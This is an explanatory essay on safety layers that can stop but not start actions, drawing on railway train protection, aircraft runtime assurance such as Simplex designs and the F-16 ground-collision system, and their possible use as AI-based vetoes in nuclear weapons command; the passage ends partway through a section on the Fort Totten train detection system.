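# Runtime Assurance, Train Protection and Reactor Trips as Models for Automation That Can Stop Nuclear Use but Never Start It

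## What is a safety layer that can only stop things?

A stop-only layer is an automatic device or program that can halt, block, delay or limit an action but cannot start one. Railways and nuclear power stations have used such layers for decades, and some aircraft now carry them. A person or a separate control system runs the train, reactor or aircraft, and the layer intervenes only when something crosses a limit that engineers set in advance. Some analysts want a comparable layer, possibly built with artificial intelligence (AI), in the systems through which governments control nuclear weapons. The general policy behind this is asymmetric automation, under which automation can prevent an action but only people can start it.

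Whether a safety layer counts as stop-only depends on the action in question. A device that applies a train's brakes starts the braking, but it is stop-only with respect to the train's movement because it cannot make the train go.

### A train at a red signal

On the evening of 21 June 2020, a Chiltern Railways passenger train left Amersham for London on the Metropolitan line of the London Underground. The signaller had given priority to an Underground train that needed to cross its path near the next station, Chalfont & Latimer, so the Chiltern train met a double yellow signal, then a single yellow, then a red. The driver noticed none of them, probably because of fatigue. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) reconstructed the events in *Signal passed at danger and subsequent near miss, Chalfont & Latimer station* (2021).

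The train passed the red signal at just under 60 mph. A trainstop, a mechanical arm that rises when the signal is red, stood beside the track signal. The arm struck the lever of a device on the train called a tripcock, which applied the emergency brake. The train stopped about 312 metres past the signal and some 530 metres short of the junction. Meanwhile, the signalling system had detected the train in the wrong place and turned the Underground train's signal from green to red, and that train's driver stopped after moving a very short distance.

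Up to this point the equipment had worked. But the Chiltern driver did not remember a red signal, and he took the braking for a false alarm, the kind caused by the lever hitting a heap of ballast or an animal. He reset the tripcock about five seconds after the train stopped. Four seconds later he set off again without first asking the signaller for permission, which the rules required. He ran through one set of points, felt a kick from the next, braked hard, and stopped about 23 metres from the Underground train at the platform. Nobody was injured.

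Safety engineers would call the train's passage past the red signal a demand, a situation in which the protection system should act. The automatic stop that followed was a trip. If the train had not been tripped, that would have been a failure on demand, or missed stop. Processing Magazine's *Glossary of Terms*, a reference list for the process industries, defines the probability of failure on demand as the chance that a safety system cannot do its job when needed. Missed stops are hard to prevent because a broken tripcock can go unnoticed until a train passes a red signal. The railway therefore tests tripcocks in service. Lineside equipment at Amersham station checks each one, and a white light goes out if the test succeeds.

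The opposite error is a spurious trip, or needless stop, in which the system acts without a demand. The driver thought he had just had one, and his experience gave him some grounds. Chiltern's trains of this type kept their tripcocks live everywhere, including on the company's national routes, where no signal has a trainstop. Every activation on those routes is therefore spurious, whereas one on the other side of the network boundary could mean a red signal. Chiltern's records show more than 100 spurious activations a year, and drivers leave an unknown number unreported. RAIB thought unclear guidance about these events might have influenced him.

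A trip helps only if it puts the system in what engineers call a safe state, a condition in which they can leave it without causing harm. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Functional safety* (2016), a standard for protective systems in process plants, describes their job as achieving or maintaining a safe state. For a train, the safe state is standing still with the brakes on, though this can still cause trouble. The Chiltern passengers waited until about 23:10, some 87 minutes after the train passed the signal, before staff could walk them along the track.

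A device is fail-safe if a fault in it leads to the safe state. The usual example is a train's air brakes, which are held off by pressure in a pipe along the train, so a burst pipe stops the train. This design causes extra spurious trips, since each such fault produces an unnecessary stop.

Resetting the tripcock at Chalfont & Latimer left it ready to trip again at the next raised trainstop. In a bypass, someone deliberately switches off or overrides the protection. On 7 March 2015, the driver of a steam-hauled passenger train in Wiltshire failed to acknowledge a cab warning within 2.7 seconds, and the brakes came on automatically. RAIB's *Dangerous occurrence at Wootton Bassett junction, Wiltshire* describes how the driver and fireman cancelled the braking after the train had slowed by only about 8 mph, which also disabled all later automatic braking. When the train approached a red signal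 shortly afterwards, the protection there could not apply the brakes, and the train stopped across the junction, which an earlier train had already cleared. RAIB's early inquiries found no equipment malfunction, so the crew caused the missed stop by the way they dealt with the earlier trip.

### Block, delay and limit

Stop-only layers differ a good deal in how much they can stop, and railway equipment shows the three main forms of the power.

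A permanent block prevents an action until the condition that caused it clears or a person with authority lifts it, however long that takes. Engineers often build such a block as an interlock, a device that prevents an action until set conditions hold. The Underground's rules impose a permanent block on a train that has passed a red signal, which must stay put until the signaller permits it to move. The trainstop stops any tripcock-fitted train that passes the signal, but nothing physical then holds the train in place, so the driver was able to end the block by himself within seconds.

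A delay lets the action go ahead after a fixed time. Britain's main lines use the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which applies the emergency brake when a train passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. The driver then cannot release the brakes for 60 seconds. The Office of Rail and Road, the rail regulator, reports in *Signals passed at danger* that serious incidents of trains passing red signals have become much rarer since TPWS was introduced. The Chiltern train carried TPWS, but the Underground's track had none of the matching equipment. Even where TPWS works, the delay only gives the driver time to think and call the signaller. The Chiltern train's driver had restarted without authority after a TPWS stop in June 2007.

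A limit lets the action go ahead at once, within bounds. Metropolitan line trains carried a device called Speed Control After Tripping, which holds a train to 10 mph for three minutes after the driver resets the tripcock. The Chiltern train lacked it. At 10 mph a train needs about two minutes to cover the 530 metres to the junction. The Chiltern train took roughly 50 seconds and was doing about 25 mph when it reached the points just beyond. The limiter would have given the driver and the signaller about another minute to notice the mistake and made a collision much less violent, but it would not have kept the train out of the junction.

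The protection that a delay or limit provides depends almost entirely on the number someone chooses. Chiltern had the same speed limiter on another class of train, but with its timer cut from three minutes to 10 seconds to reduce the delays that spurious trips caused on the national network. A train at 10 mph travels about 45 metres in 10 seconds. RAIB judged that this setting had minimal practical effect as protection, and London Underground said it had not known about the setting.

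The near miss did not lead to a stronger device on these trains. Chiltern and London Underground agreed that TPWS would be the best remedy. But Stewart (2025), writing for the regulator, told the investigators in *RAIB Report* that the costs outweighed the benefits without government funding, and that Chiltern expected to replace the trains within five years. The trains will keep their tripcocks until then. Chiltern also argued that adding the speed limiter to trains so close to retirement would be disproportionate.

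In nuclear command, a block would hold a launch order until a person or condition released it, and a delay would hold it for a set number of minutes. A limit would let the order through in reduced form, perhaps with fewer weapons or without certain targets. These forms are less distinct than on a railway because there may be so little time. If a government believes that incoming missiles will destroy its own within ten minutes, it would see a fifteen-minute delay as a permanent block on launching them. In a slower crisis, the same delay might do no harm.

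### Always and never

Nuclear forces have to meet two requirements at once. According to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the president authorizes it, and must never detonate otherwise. The political scientist Giles David Arceneaux applies both requirements to launch orders and treats the resulting "always/never dilemma" as a fundamental problem of nuclear command. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, include detection in the "always" requirement, so authorized people must be able to detect a threat that calls for a nuclear response as well as launch that response.

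Positive control is the set of measures that ensure nuclear weapons are used when properly ordered. Communications that can still carry an order after an attack belong to it. Negative control is the set of measures that ensure the weapons are never used by accident or without authority, such as the rule that nobody may have access to a weapon alone. (Official American usage is looser. The Department of Defense also speaks of "positive control" when it means keeping secure custody of a weapon.)

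Safety and military value often do not conflict. The Department of Defense requires that in normal conditions, before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an accident such as an aircraft crash, the limit is one in a million. Designers can make a warhead very unlikely to detonate in a burning aircraft without reducing its military value, since nobody wants it to detonate there.

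A president may give a mistaken launch order because of a false warning, and devices further down the line may have no way to distinguish it from a proper order by the same president. Both orders can carry the same codes and arrive through the same channels, so a lock that checks only authority will pass both. To stop only the mistaken order, a layer would have to assess something else, such as whether the warning is real, and it could then block a proper order or still pass a mistaken one.

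### The idea, its appeal and the first doubt

In nuclear command, asymmetric automation would be an automatic layer that could block or delay the use of nuclear weapons but could not start it. Only people could order a launch. The layer's core would be a monitor, the part that watches a system and determines whether to intervene.

As of early December 2026, no AI layer of this kind is publicly known to be in service. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, found the integration of AI into American nuclear operations "taking a back seat" to other military uses, though work continued in areas such as the cybersecurity of command networks. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that American early-warning systems detect and track missiles semi-automatically and that human operators still interpret the results. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's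 *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* says AI is entering the nuclear enterprise through intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. None of the three describes software with a veto over launch, but this is weaker evidence that no such software is in service because governments publish little about how launch orders travel. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements between states must still turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

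A safety layer that can only stop launches is appealing because its errors seem less dangerous than those of software that can launch weapons, which might start a nuclear war through a fault. The layer can miss a launch it should have stopped, which then proceeds as it would have without the layer, or it can stop a launch it should have allowed, which leaves the weapons where they are. Neither error fires a weapon that people had not already ordered. This matters because automation tends to do badly in situations its designers did not foresee, and a nuclear crisis is likely to be one. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, thought that well-used automation could reduce accidents and buy time for leaders, but they also called it brittle and poor at reading events in context. A stop-only design seems to offer those benefits while limiting the damage from brittleness.

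A missed stop leaves things no worse than having no layer only if people are as careful with the layer as they were without it. Horowitz and colleagues warn of automation bias, in which users defer to a system during a crisis instead of using their own judgment. An officer who doubts a warning might take the lack of a stop as confirmation and pass on an order he would otherwise have questioned.

False stops raise a more serious doubt here, because a wrongful block defeats positive control. A tripcock that hits a heap of ballast makes a train late, but a layer that blocks a proper launch order prevents the state from carrying out the threat on which its deterrent rests. Even before any order is given, an adversary who believes that the layer might block retaliation is deterred less and somewhat more tempted to attack, so the layer could make nuclear use more likely. States that already worry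 that their forces might not survive a first strike have the most to lose. Horowitz and colleagues expect such states to be the most willing to accept risky automation for the sake of retaliation, so they seem unlikely to welcome automation that could prevent it.

An obvious answer is to let people lift the block. But if a commander can lift it in five seconds, as the Chiltern driver cleared his tripcock, it will give little protection against a commander who sincerely believes a false warning. Requiring several people and half an hour to lift it would give more protection, but a proper order might then arrive too late.

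## How does runtime assurance bound an untrusted flight controller?

In runtime assurance, a monitor watches an unproven flight controller in operation, and a safety layer replaces or limits the controller's commands when they would lead to harm. The controller can be a neural network, a complicated autopilot or a human pilot. Because an aeroplane can't stop and wait as a train can, the safety layer has to fly the aircraft itself, at least for a few seconds.

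Engineers use runtime assurance because they often cannot prove a complicated controller safe in advance. In commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion flight hours (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*). No test programme could fly a neural network long enough to demonstrate that rate. With runtime assurance, engineers prove a small safety layer correct and leave the complicated controller unproven, so they can change the controller without repeating the proof. The layer also adds parts that can fail, and Hobbs and colleagues advise against it where a simple controller would be enough.

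### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the late 1990s. An advanced controller normally flies the aircraft and can be arbitrarily complex. A backup controller is simpler and less capable, but engineers trust it to do one thing well, such as levelling the wings and climbing. A monitor checks the aircraft's state many times a second, and a switch passes on commands from the controller the monitor selects.

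The difficult part is deciding when to switch. The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still keep the aircraft within its safety limits. Waiting until the aircraft breaks a limit is too late, because a moving vehicle has momentum. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. The car has not hit anything yet, so it has broken no rule, but braking can no longer prevent the crash.

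To state this exactly, let $A$ be the set of allowed states, such as all those in which the car has not hit the wall. Let $\phi_b(t;x)$ be the state that the system reaches after $t$ seconds if it starts in state $x$ and the backup controller is in charge. The recoverable region $R$ contains every state from which the backup keeps the system within the allowed set from then on:

$$R = \{x : \phi_b(t;x) \in A \text{ for all } t \ge 0\}$$

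Now let $F_T(x)$ be the set of all states that the system could reach within the next decision interval, of length $T$, whatever the advanced controller commands. The switching rule is:

$$\text{keep the advanced controller if } F_T(x) \subseteq R; \text{ otherwise switch to the backup.}$$

If the system starts inside the recoverable region, this rule keeps it there. Whenever the monitor leaves the advanced controller in charge, every state that could follow before the next check is recoverable. Whenever the monitor switches to the backup, the backup takes over from a recoverable state and, by the definition of $R$, can keep the system safe. This holds whatever commands the advanced controller issues, even random ones, provided that the monitor, the switch and the backup all work and the engineers' model of the vehicle is accurate.

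A monitor with a long decision interval has to intervene earlier, and many of its interventions will turn out to have been unnecessary. For example, a car heading for a wall at 20 m/s (about 45 mph), with brakes that can slow it by 8 m/s every second, needs 25 metres to stop. If the advanced controller can accelerate by up to 3 m/s every second and the monitor checks twice a second, the car could cover a little over 10 metres before the next check and reach 21.5 m/s, from which it needs 29 metres to stop. The monitor has to switch to braking at about 39 metres from the wall. With ten checks a second, it could wait until about 28 metres.

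Engineers can reduce this caution if the monitor can read each command before it takes effect, because the monitor then needs to check only the state that command would lead to. To determine which states are recoverable, they can calculate the whole region of recoverable states beforehand and store it, which is fast in operation but often impractical for a complicated aircraft. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state and check that it ends safely, for example with the car parked or the aircraft flying a clear holding circle. Simulation works better in a changing environment, but its errors grow with the length of the forecast, so designers add a buffer.

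The monitor also needs a rule for giving control back. If it does so as soon as the danger condition clears, the system may flip rapidly between the two controllers, which engineers call chattering. A latched design keeps the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed time, a particular flight path or a reset by a person. The tripcock on the Chiltern train was also latched, and its release condition was a reset by the driver.

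### Filtering instead of switching

Switching is abrupt, and many newer designs adjust the advanced controller's command instead of replacing it. They commonly rely on a control barrier function, a formula $h(x)$ that is positive inside the safe region and zero on its edge. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy

$$\dot h(x) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the designer chooses. (The general version allows other increasing functions of $h$.) Far from the edge, $h$ may fall quickly. At the edge, it may not fall at all. Among the commands that pass this test, the filter picks the one closest to what the advanced controller requested.

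For the car above, a suitable $h$ is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. With $\alpha$ set to 1 per second and the car at 20 m/s, the filter blocks further acceleration at 45 metres from the wall, requires at least half braking at 35 metres, and requires full braking at 25 metres. It intervenes earlier and more gently than a Simplex monitor with very frequent checks, which would leave the driver free until just before 25 metres and then apply the brakes fully.

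When Hobbs and colleagues simulated both methods on a simple vehicle accelerating towards an obstacle, the filters were slightly more conservative than the switches. Designers can tune this through $\alpha$. Finding a valid $h$ is harder, because the vehicle must always have some command available that satisfies the inequality. In operation the filter may still fail to find one, for instance after a gust that the model left out, so Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller.

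Filtering resembles the speed limiter that the Chiltern train lacked. Filtering works best when commands can vary by small amounts, as a pilot's stick movements do. Launch orders vary in much coarser steps, so switching is the closer model for nuclear command.

### Black-Box Simplex

Ordinary Simplex needs a backup controller that engineers have proved safe from every state in which it might take over. Proving this for a fast aircraft flying among others can be nearly as hard as proving the advanced controller safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) removed this requirement in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (cyber-physical systems, or computers that control physical machinery). In their design, both controllers can be wrong, and safety depends on a decision module that always keeps a checked plan stored.

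At each step, the advanced controller proposes one command, and the backup controller extends it into a plan that ends somewhere safe. The decision module simulates the plan and accepts it only if it is permanently safe, meaning that the system stays within its limits throughout the plan and would continue to do so if it repeated the last command forever. An accepted plan replaces the stored one. If the module rejects the plan or runs out of time to check it, it keeps the old one. Either way, the aircraft carries out the next command of the stored plan.

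Mehmood and colleagues prove two theorems about this arrangement. By the safety theorem, a system never leaves its limits, whatever its two controllers produce, if it starts with a permanently safe plan and its decision module accepts only permanently safe plans. This holds because the stored plan is safe at the start and the module only ever replaces it with another safe plan, so the stored plan is safe at every step.

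That theorem alone is of little use, because a module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy it. The transparency theorem deals with needless interventions. It guarantees that the advanced controller's command goes through at every step if each command leaves some permanently safe plan available, the backup always finds such a plan when one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan it receives. Real controllers will not fully meet these conditions, so experiments are needed to determine how often the layer intervenes in practice.

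The main experiment simulated groups of F-16s spaced evenly around a circle, flying at 807 feet per second towards the opposite side. Without intervention, they would collide in the middle. The backup controller was a set of neural networks compressed from a collision-avoidance system for drones. Engineers had mostly analysed that system with two aircraft at a time, so larger groups were a fair way to test an unreliable backup. The decision module required the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

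| Aircraft | Closest approach, neural networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the neural networks were safe both alone and under Black-Box Simplex. Alone, they sent the aircraft on wide detours, whereas Black-Box Simplex let them fly much closer to their direct routes. Checking each plan made the system less intrusive as well as safer. With 15 aircraft, the group formed a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

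These are simulations, and the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model inside the decision module. The starting plan had every aircraft flying clockwise circles forever, which is permanently safe only if one ignores fuel. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, note that the design is a poor fit for a system if its checks often run out of time, because the aircraft then keeps falling back on old plans. They also developed a way to blend commands from the two controllers across a group, which reduces the disruption when the layer steps in.

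### What the aviation standard requires

Aviation has a published standard for such layers, F3269-21, from the standards organisation ASTM International. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) mainly addresses unmanned aircraft, though it can also apply to crewed ones. It uses the word "assured" for anything backed by enough evidence that it works, and it sets these requirements:

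| Component | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Complex function (the advanced controller) | It needs no assurance, but designers should not use the layer to make up for poor design. |
| Input manager | It must screen unassured data, check all data for consistency, and report their accuracy and delay. |
| Safety monitor | It must evaluate behaviour continuously, detect that the aircraft will leave its safe state, and select exactly one source of commands. It must be able to switch to a backup, between backups, and back to the complex function. |
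| Switch | It must take instructions only from the monitor and always pass on exactly one source. |
| Recovery function (the backup controller) | It must use only assured data, have its output ready when the monitor selects it, and keep the system within the set bounds. |

The designer must also set two limits. The outer limit marks the edge of safe operation, and crossing it means the layer has failed. The monitor acts at a trigger threshold inside the outer limit, and the margin between them must allow for every delay from sensing the problem to completing the recovery. Finally, the designer must work out the layer's coverage, the set of conditions where both a working monitor and a working backup exist. The system may operate only in those conditions. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues about the standard when it was still a draft, explains that designers must close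 any gap in coverage with a new monitor or backup, or else forbid flight in the uncovered conditions.

The standard is stricter about missed stops than about false ones. It requires a system to detect danger and keep the aircraft within bounds, but only recommends keeping false alarms to an acceptable rate, for which it gives no figure. This makes sense for a small drone, where a false alarm usually means an interrupted flight, but a nuclear version would have to be stricter about false stops.

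### Machine-learned controllers in flight

Several of the standard's worked examples use machine learning as the untrusted controller and conventional software as the monitor. Using AI as the monitor is a separate and harder proposal. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an autopilot for light aircraft that keeps learning in flight. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, the runtime assurance layer hands control to a conventional backup. As a further backup, the human pilot can disengage the autopilot or take the yoke.

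Another example is an experimental unmanned aircraft whose neural network learns the differences between the designers' model and the real machine. Its backup is a human safety pilot, which is common in flight tests of autonomous vehicles. The example closest to a pure stop is a German cargo drone, whose runtime assurance layer ends the flight if the drone crosses a set boundary, so that it cannot continue over a populated area. Researchers also use similar layers, called shields, to prevent a controller from wrecking the vehicle while it is still learning by trial and error.

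Learned controllers are flying harder maneuvers. AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* (2026) relays a report that US Air Force test pilots used AI aboard the X-62A, an experimental fighter, to evade a simulated missile. The reported result is evidence of what learned software can do in the air, but it provides little evidence about whether a safety layer can contain such software, because it concerns the evasion and not any intervention by a monitor.

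### The F-16's ground-collision system

The best-known runtime assurance system in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), guards against errors by human pilots. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

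Auto GCAS is a Simplex design. The pilot is the advanced controller, and ASTM's ground-collision example classes even a licensed pilot as an "unassured function". The backup is a single fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull. The monitor continually predicts the path this manoeuvre would take from the aircraft's present position and compares it with a stored terrain map. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed it with Lockheed Martin, the system uses GPS and acts at the last instant. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

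The designers of Auto GCAS ranked its goals in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. Under the first goal, Auto GCAS must not act during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a system it depends on has failed. Under the second, it must not act during landings. The designers thus accepted that it would fail to prevent some collisions in order to avoid causing accidents. Any layer that can move the controls can cause an accident. Boeing's MCAS and the flight computers of Qantas Flight 72 both pushed airliners' noses down in response to false data.

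A simplified dive shows how late the system can wait. Suppose that an aircraft is descending at 30 degrees and 200 m/s (about 390 knots) over flat ground, so that it loses 100 metres of height every second. If it takes 1.5 seconds to level the wings and build up the pull, the aircraft loses 150 metres before it starts to recover. In a 5 g pull-up, gravity cancels roughly 1 g, which leaves about 4 g to bend the flight path upwards. The aircraft then follows an arc of radius

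$$r = \frac{v^2}{4g} = \frac{200^2}{4 \times 9.81} \approx 1{,}020 \text{ m}$$

and loses a further $r(1-\cos 30^\circ) \approx 137$ metres before it is level. The total is roughly 290 metres. A monitor that waited until 200 metres would be watching an undamaged aircraft that nothing could save. In a 60-degree dive at the same speed, the same arithmetic gives about 770 metres, so no single trigger height will do, and the monitor has to recalculate continually.

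Acting much earlier would also be a mistake, because the system would then take over from pilots who had the dive under control. The designers call an intervention nuisance-free if it comes after an alert pilot would already have pulled up. To find that point, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly at the ground at various speeds and angles and start an aggressive recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. From the results, the designers decided to count an intervention as nuisance-free if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the manoeuvre would just clear the ground. (This margin is separate from the 1.5-second delay in the example.) In the 30-degree dive, the monitor therefore has to act between about 440 and 290 metres, late enough not to annoy the pilot but early enough to avoid a crash.

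Annoyance matters because pilots can turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off and lose all its protection. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, start one by hand, or choose a setting with smaller buffers for low-level flying. Hobbs and colleagues report that having an off switch increased pilots' trust.

The override does little to weaken protection in cases like the one over Arizona, because an unconscious pilot cannot use it. But a pilot who is awake and wrongly sure of his position could override a correct intervention, and a leader who believes a false missile warning is more like that pilot. The success of Auto GCAS with an override therefore does not show that a nuclear layer with one would work.

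The system's record is good. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups in testing without a failure. This shows only that the failure rate is probably below about 1 in 560 in conditions like those tested. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* gives the highest published count, 12 F-16s and three F-22s, and so at least 15 pilots. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports that one of the F-22 pilots became disoriented while flying on instruments in Alaska in June 2020. None of these counts includes crashes that the system failed to prevent or needless pull-ups, so they cannot give an error rate.

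Air forces evidently find the record persuasive. The F-35 has carried the system since 2019, and Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the F-16 version is being upgraded. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will begin fitting Auto GCAS to its Super Hornets and Growlers. In December 2026, Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Israel's defence ministry had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for a system on its F-16s that can take over from an unconscious pilot.

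## How does automatic train protection decide when to brake?

In automatic train protection, an onboard computer continually calculates the distance the train needs to stop and applies the brakes if the driver is about to run out of room. The F-16's ground-collision system decides when to pull up in much the same way. A train's path is easier to predict than an aircraft's because it follows the track, but steel wheels have little grip on steel rails, so the computer has to calculate far ahead. For one high-speed train at 300 km/h, *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (European Union Agency for Railways, 2020) gives a distance of 7.5 km from the first prompt to the driver to the stopping point.

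### The braking curve

The computer needs the train's speed, its position and the point it must not pass. In the European Train Control System (ETCS), the standard system for Europe's railways, sensors on the train measure its speed and the distance it has travelled. Beacons between the rails, called balises, correct the position whenever the train passes over one. Trackside equipment sends a movement authority, which is permission to run to a stated point, along with the slopes and speed limits on the way. The computer also holds data about the train's brakes, loaded before the journey.

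In simplified form, the distance a train needs is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t$ the delay before the brakes take hold, $a$ the rate at which they slow the train, and $m$ a safety margin. Take a train at 160 km/h (44.4 m/s) with a delay of 3 seconds and brakes that slow it by 0.7 m/s every second. It covers 133 metres before the brakes take hold and another 1,411 metres while braking, so it needs about 1,540 metres plus the margin. At half the speed it would need only about 420 metres. A braking curve shows how the train's speed would fall over the remaining distance if the brakes came on.

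ERA works through a more realistic case, in which a three-coach train travels down a gentle slope at 160 km/h. The driver gets a prompt to brake 2,107 metres before the stopping point. If he does nothing for nine seconds, the train starts to exceed the permitted speed, and the display and an audible warning alert him. Four seconds later, with about 1,530 metres left, the computer triggers the emergency brake. On some trains, the computer applies the gentler ordinary brakes first, because frequent emergency braking damages both train and track.

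The computer intervenes this early because it assumes poor conditions. With its brakes fully on and working normally, this train could stop in about 760 metres on level track. The computer's calculation allows for the slope, wet rails, a speed measurement error of almost 3%, and the 3.5 seconds that the brakes take to build up. It also assumes brakes so weak that, on dry rails, the train would brake less well in only one emergency stop in 100 million. The organisation that runs the track chooses that one-in-100-million figure, so the margin is partly a policy decision.

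The system allows more distance for stopping when it has less precise information. When ERA repeats the calculation for the same train using a single percentage to describe its brakes instead of detailed data, the total distance grows from 2,107 to 2,464 metres. Trains must then run further apart, so the line can carry fewer of them. Designers of a nuclear layer would face a similar trade-off. The less they knew about the situations it would meet, the more proper orders it would have to hold up for a given level of protection.

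### Spot checks and continuous supervision

Britain's TPWS can act only where the railway has put transmitters on the track. One is beside each fitted signal, and many signals also have a pair some way before them. Equipment on the train checks the train's speed by timing it between the two. Without this earlier check, the system would act only after the train had passed the red signal, which ERA compares to "a parachute that opens up too close from the ground".

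ETCS in its full form recalculates the stopping distance several times a second. Positive Train Control, the American system, also supervises trains continuously, and US law requires it to prevent four kinds of accident.

| System | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| TPWS | Most collisions that would follow from passing a fitted red signal | Passing an unfitted signal, or speeding between the places where it checks |
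| ETCS, full supervision | Speeding, and running past the end of a movement authority, if the brakes perform as predicted | A collision caused by a wrong movement authority |
| Positive Train Control | Collisions between trains, derailments from speeding, entry into work zones, and running through a wrongly set switch | Some low-speed collisions when a driver has permission to proceed on sight |

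Continuous supervision still depends on up-to-date information. On ETCS lines that use only balises, the onboard computer receives the update that the signal ahead has cleared when the train reaches the next balise. Until then the computer holds the train to the old limit, and the driver may have to brake for a signal that is already green. ERA advises placing extra balises near the point where braking would begin, but that point differs between fast passenger trains and heavy freight trains. Radio avoids the problem because it can update the train's movement authority anywhere.

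A collision at Elstow, near Bedford, on 19 June 2026 shows what can happen where nothing enforces a red signal. White (2026) reports in *Interim report released on Elstow train collision in Bedfordshire* that a passenger train's emergency brakes had unexpectedly stopped it on the main line. According to Railnews (2026), the signalling equipment detected the stopped train and would have turned the signal behind it red. The next train passed that signal at 58 mph, accelerated, and braked only about ten seconds before it hit the first train at 49 mph. Its driver died, and more than 160 passengers were hurt.

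Vibe 107.6's *Train driver who died in crash that injured 100 passed red signal* quotes the head of the train drivers' union as saying that TPWS was not installed there and would have prevented the accident. Britain fitted TPWS mainly at signals that protect junctions, and this was a collision from behind on a single track. Whether TPWS would have prevented it depends on how far beyond the signal the first train stood. A train at 58 mph that slows by 1 m/s every second needs about 340 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before the brakes reach full force. Even late automatic braking would probably have made the impact much less violent.

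### What the record shows

Fatal collisions led to both the British and American mandates. At Southall in west London in 1997, a train passed a red signal and seven people died. The government made regulations in 1999 requiring train protection. That October, another train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, and 31 people died. The railway finished fitting TPWS around the end of 2003. In the United States, a commuter train ran past a red signal at Chatsworth, California, in September 2008 and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Congress required Positive Train Control on many main lines the following month, but the railways did not finish installing it until December 2020.

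After the Ladbroke Grove crash, no passenger on Britain's main lines died in a collision caused by a train running past its stopping point until 2024. Train protection is part of the reason, along with safer carriages and better driver training. RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) finds that the railway is safer than in 2005 "by virtually all significant measures".

The Office of Rail and Road (ORR) has reported a continuing rise in signals passed at danger, while the number of high-risk events stayed relatively stable. This is roughly what one would expect from TPWS, because it often brakes the train only after it has passed the signal, which limits the consequences of the driver's mistake but doesn't prevent it. The number of signals passed at danger is therefore a poor measure of how well TPWS works.

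Britain's train protection is weaker against speeding. TPWS checks speed only at selected places, and most British lines do not yet have ETCS. ORR's *Annual report of health and safety on Britain's railways 2025 to 2026* (2026) calls speeding "one of the most significant and insufficiently controlled risks on the railway".

The passenger death in 2024 happened on a line that does have ETCS. In October that year, a train near Talerddig in Wales ran about 1,080 metres past its intended stopping point and hit another train head-on, according to RAIB's *Collision between two passenger trains near Talerddig* (2026). The rails were slippery, and RAIB examined the equipment that drops sand to improve grip. ETCS can order the brakes but cannot make the wheels grip. The target for its onboard equipment is to fail to order braking no more than about once in a billion hours, but this target does not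 cover the brakes themselves, and ERA describes braking on wet rails as extremely difficult to model.

### Fort Totten

In railway engineering, a right-side failure causes a needless stop but leaves the railway protected, as when a fault turns a signal red with no train ahead. A wrong-side failure removes protection and causes a missed stop, as when a signal shows green with a train ahead. Fail-safe design tries to make nearly every fault a right-side failure, usually through the rule that loss of power or signal means stop. In nuclear command, the same rule would let an attacker block a launch by cutting communications.

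The Washington Metro followed this rule in detecting its trains. It divided the track into sections, each with its own track circuit, in which a transmitter at one end sends an electrical signal through the rails to a receiver at the other. If the signal arrives, it energises a relay, and the system treats the section as empty. A train's wheels divert the signal, so the relay loses power and the system treats the section as occupied. A power cut or broken wire has the same effect, so the system stops approaching trains even if the section is empty.

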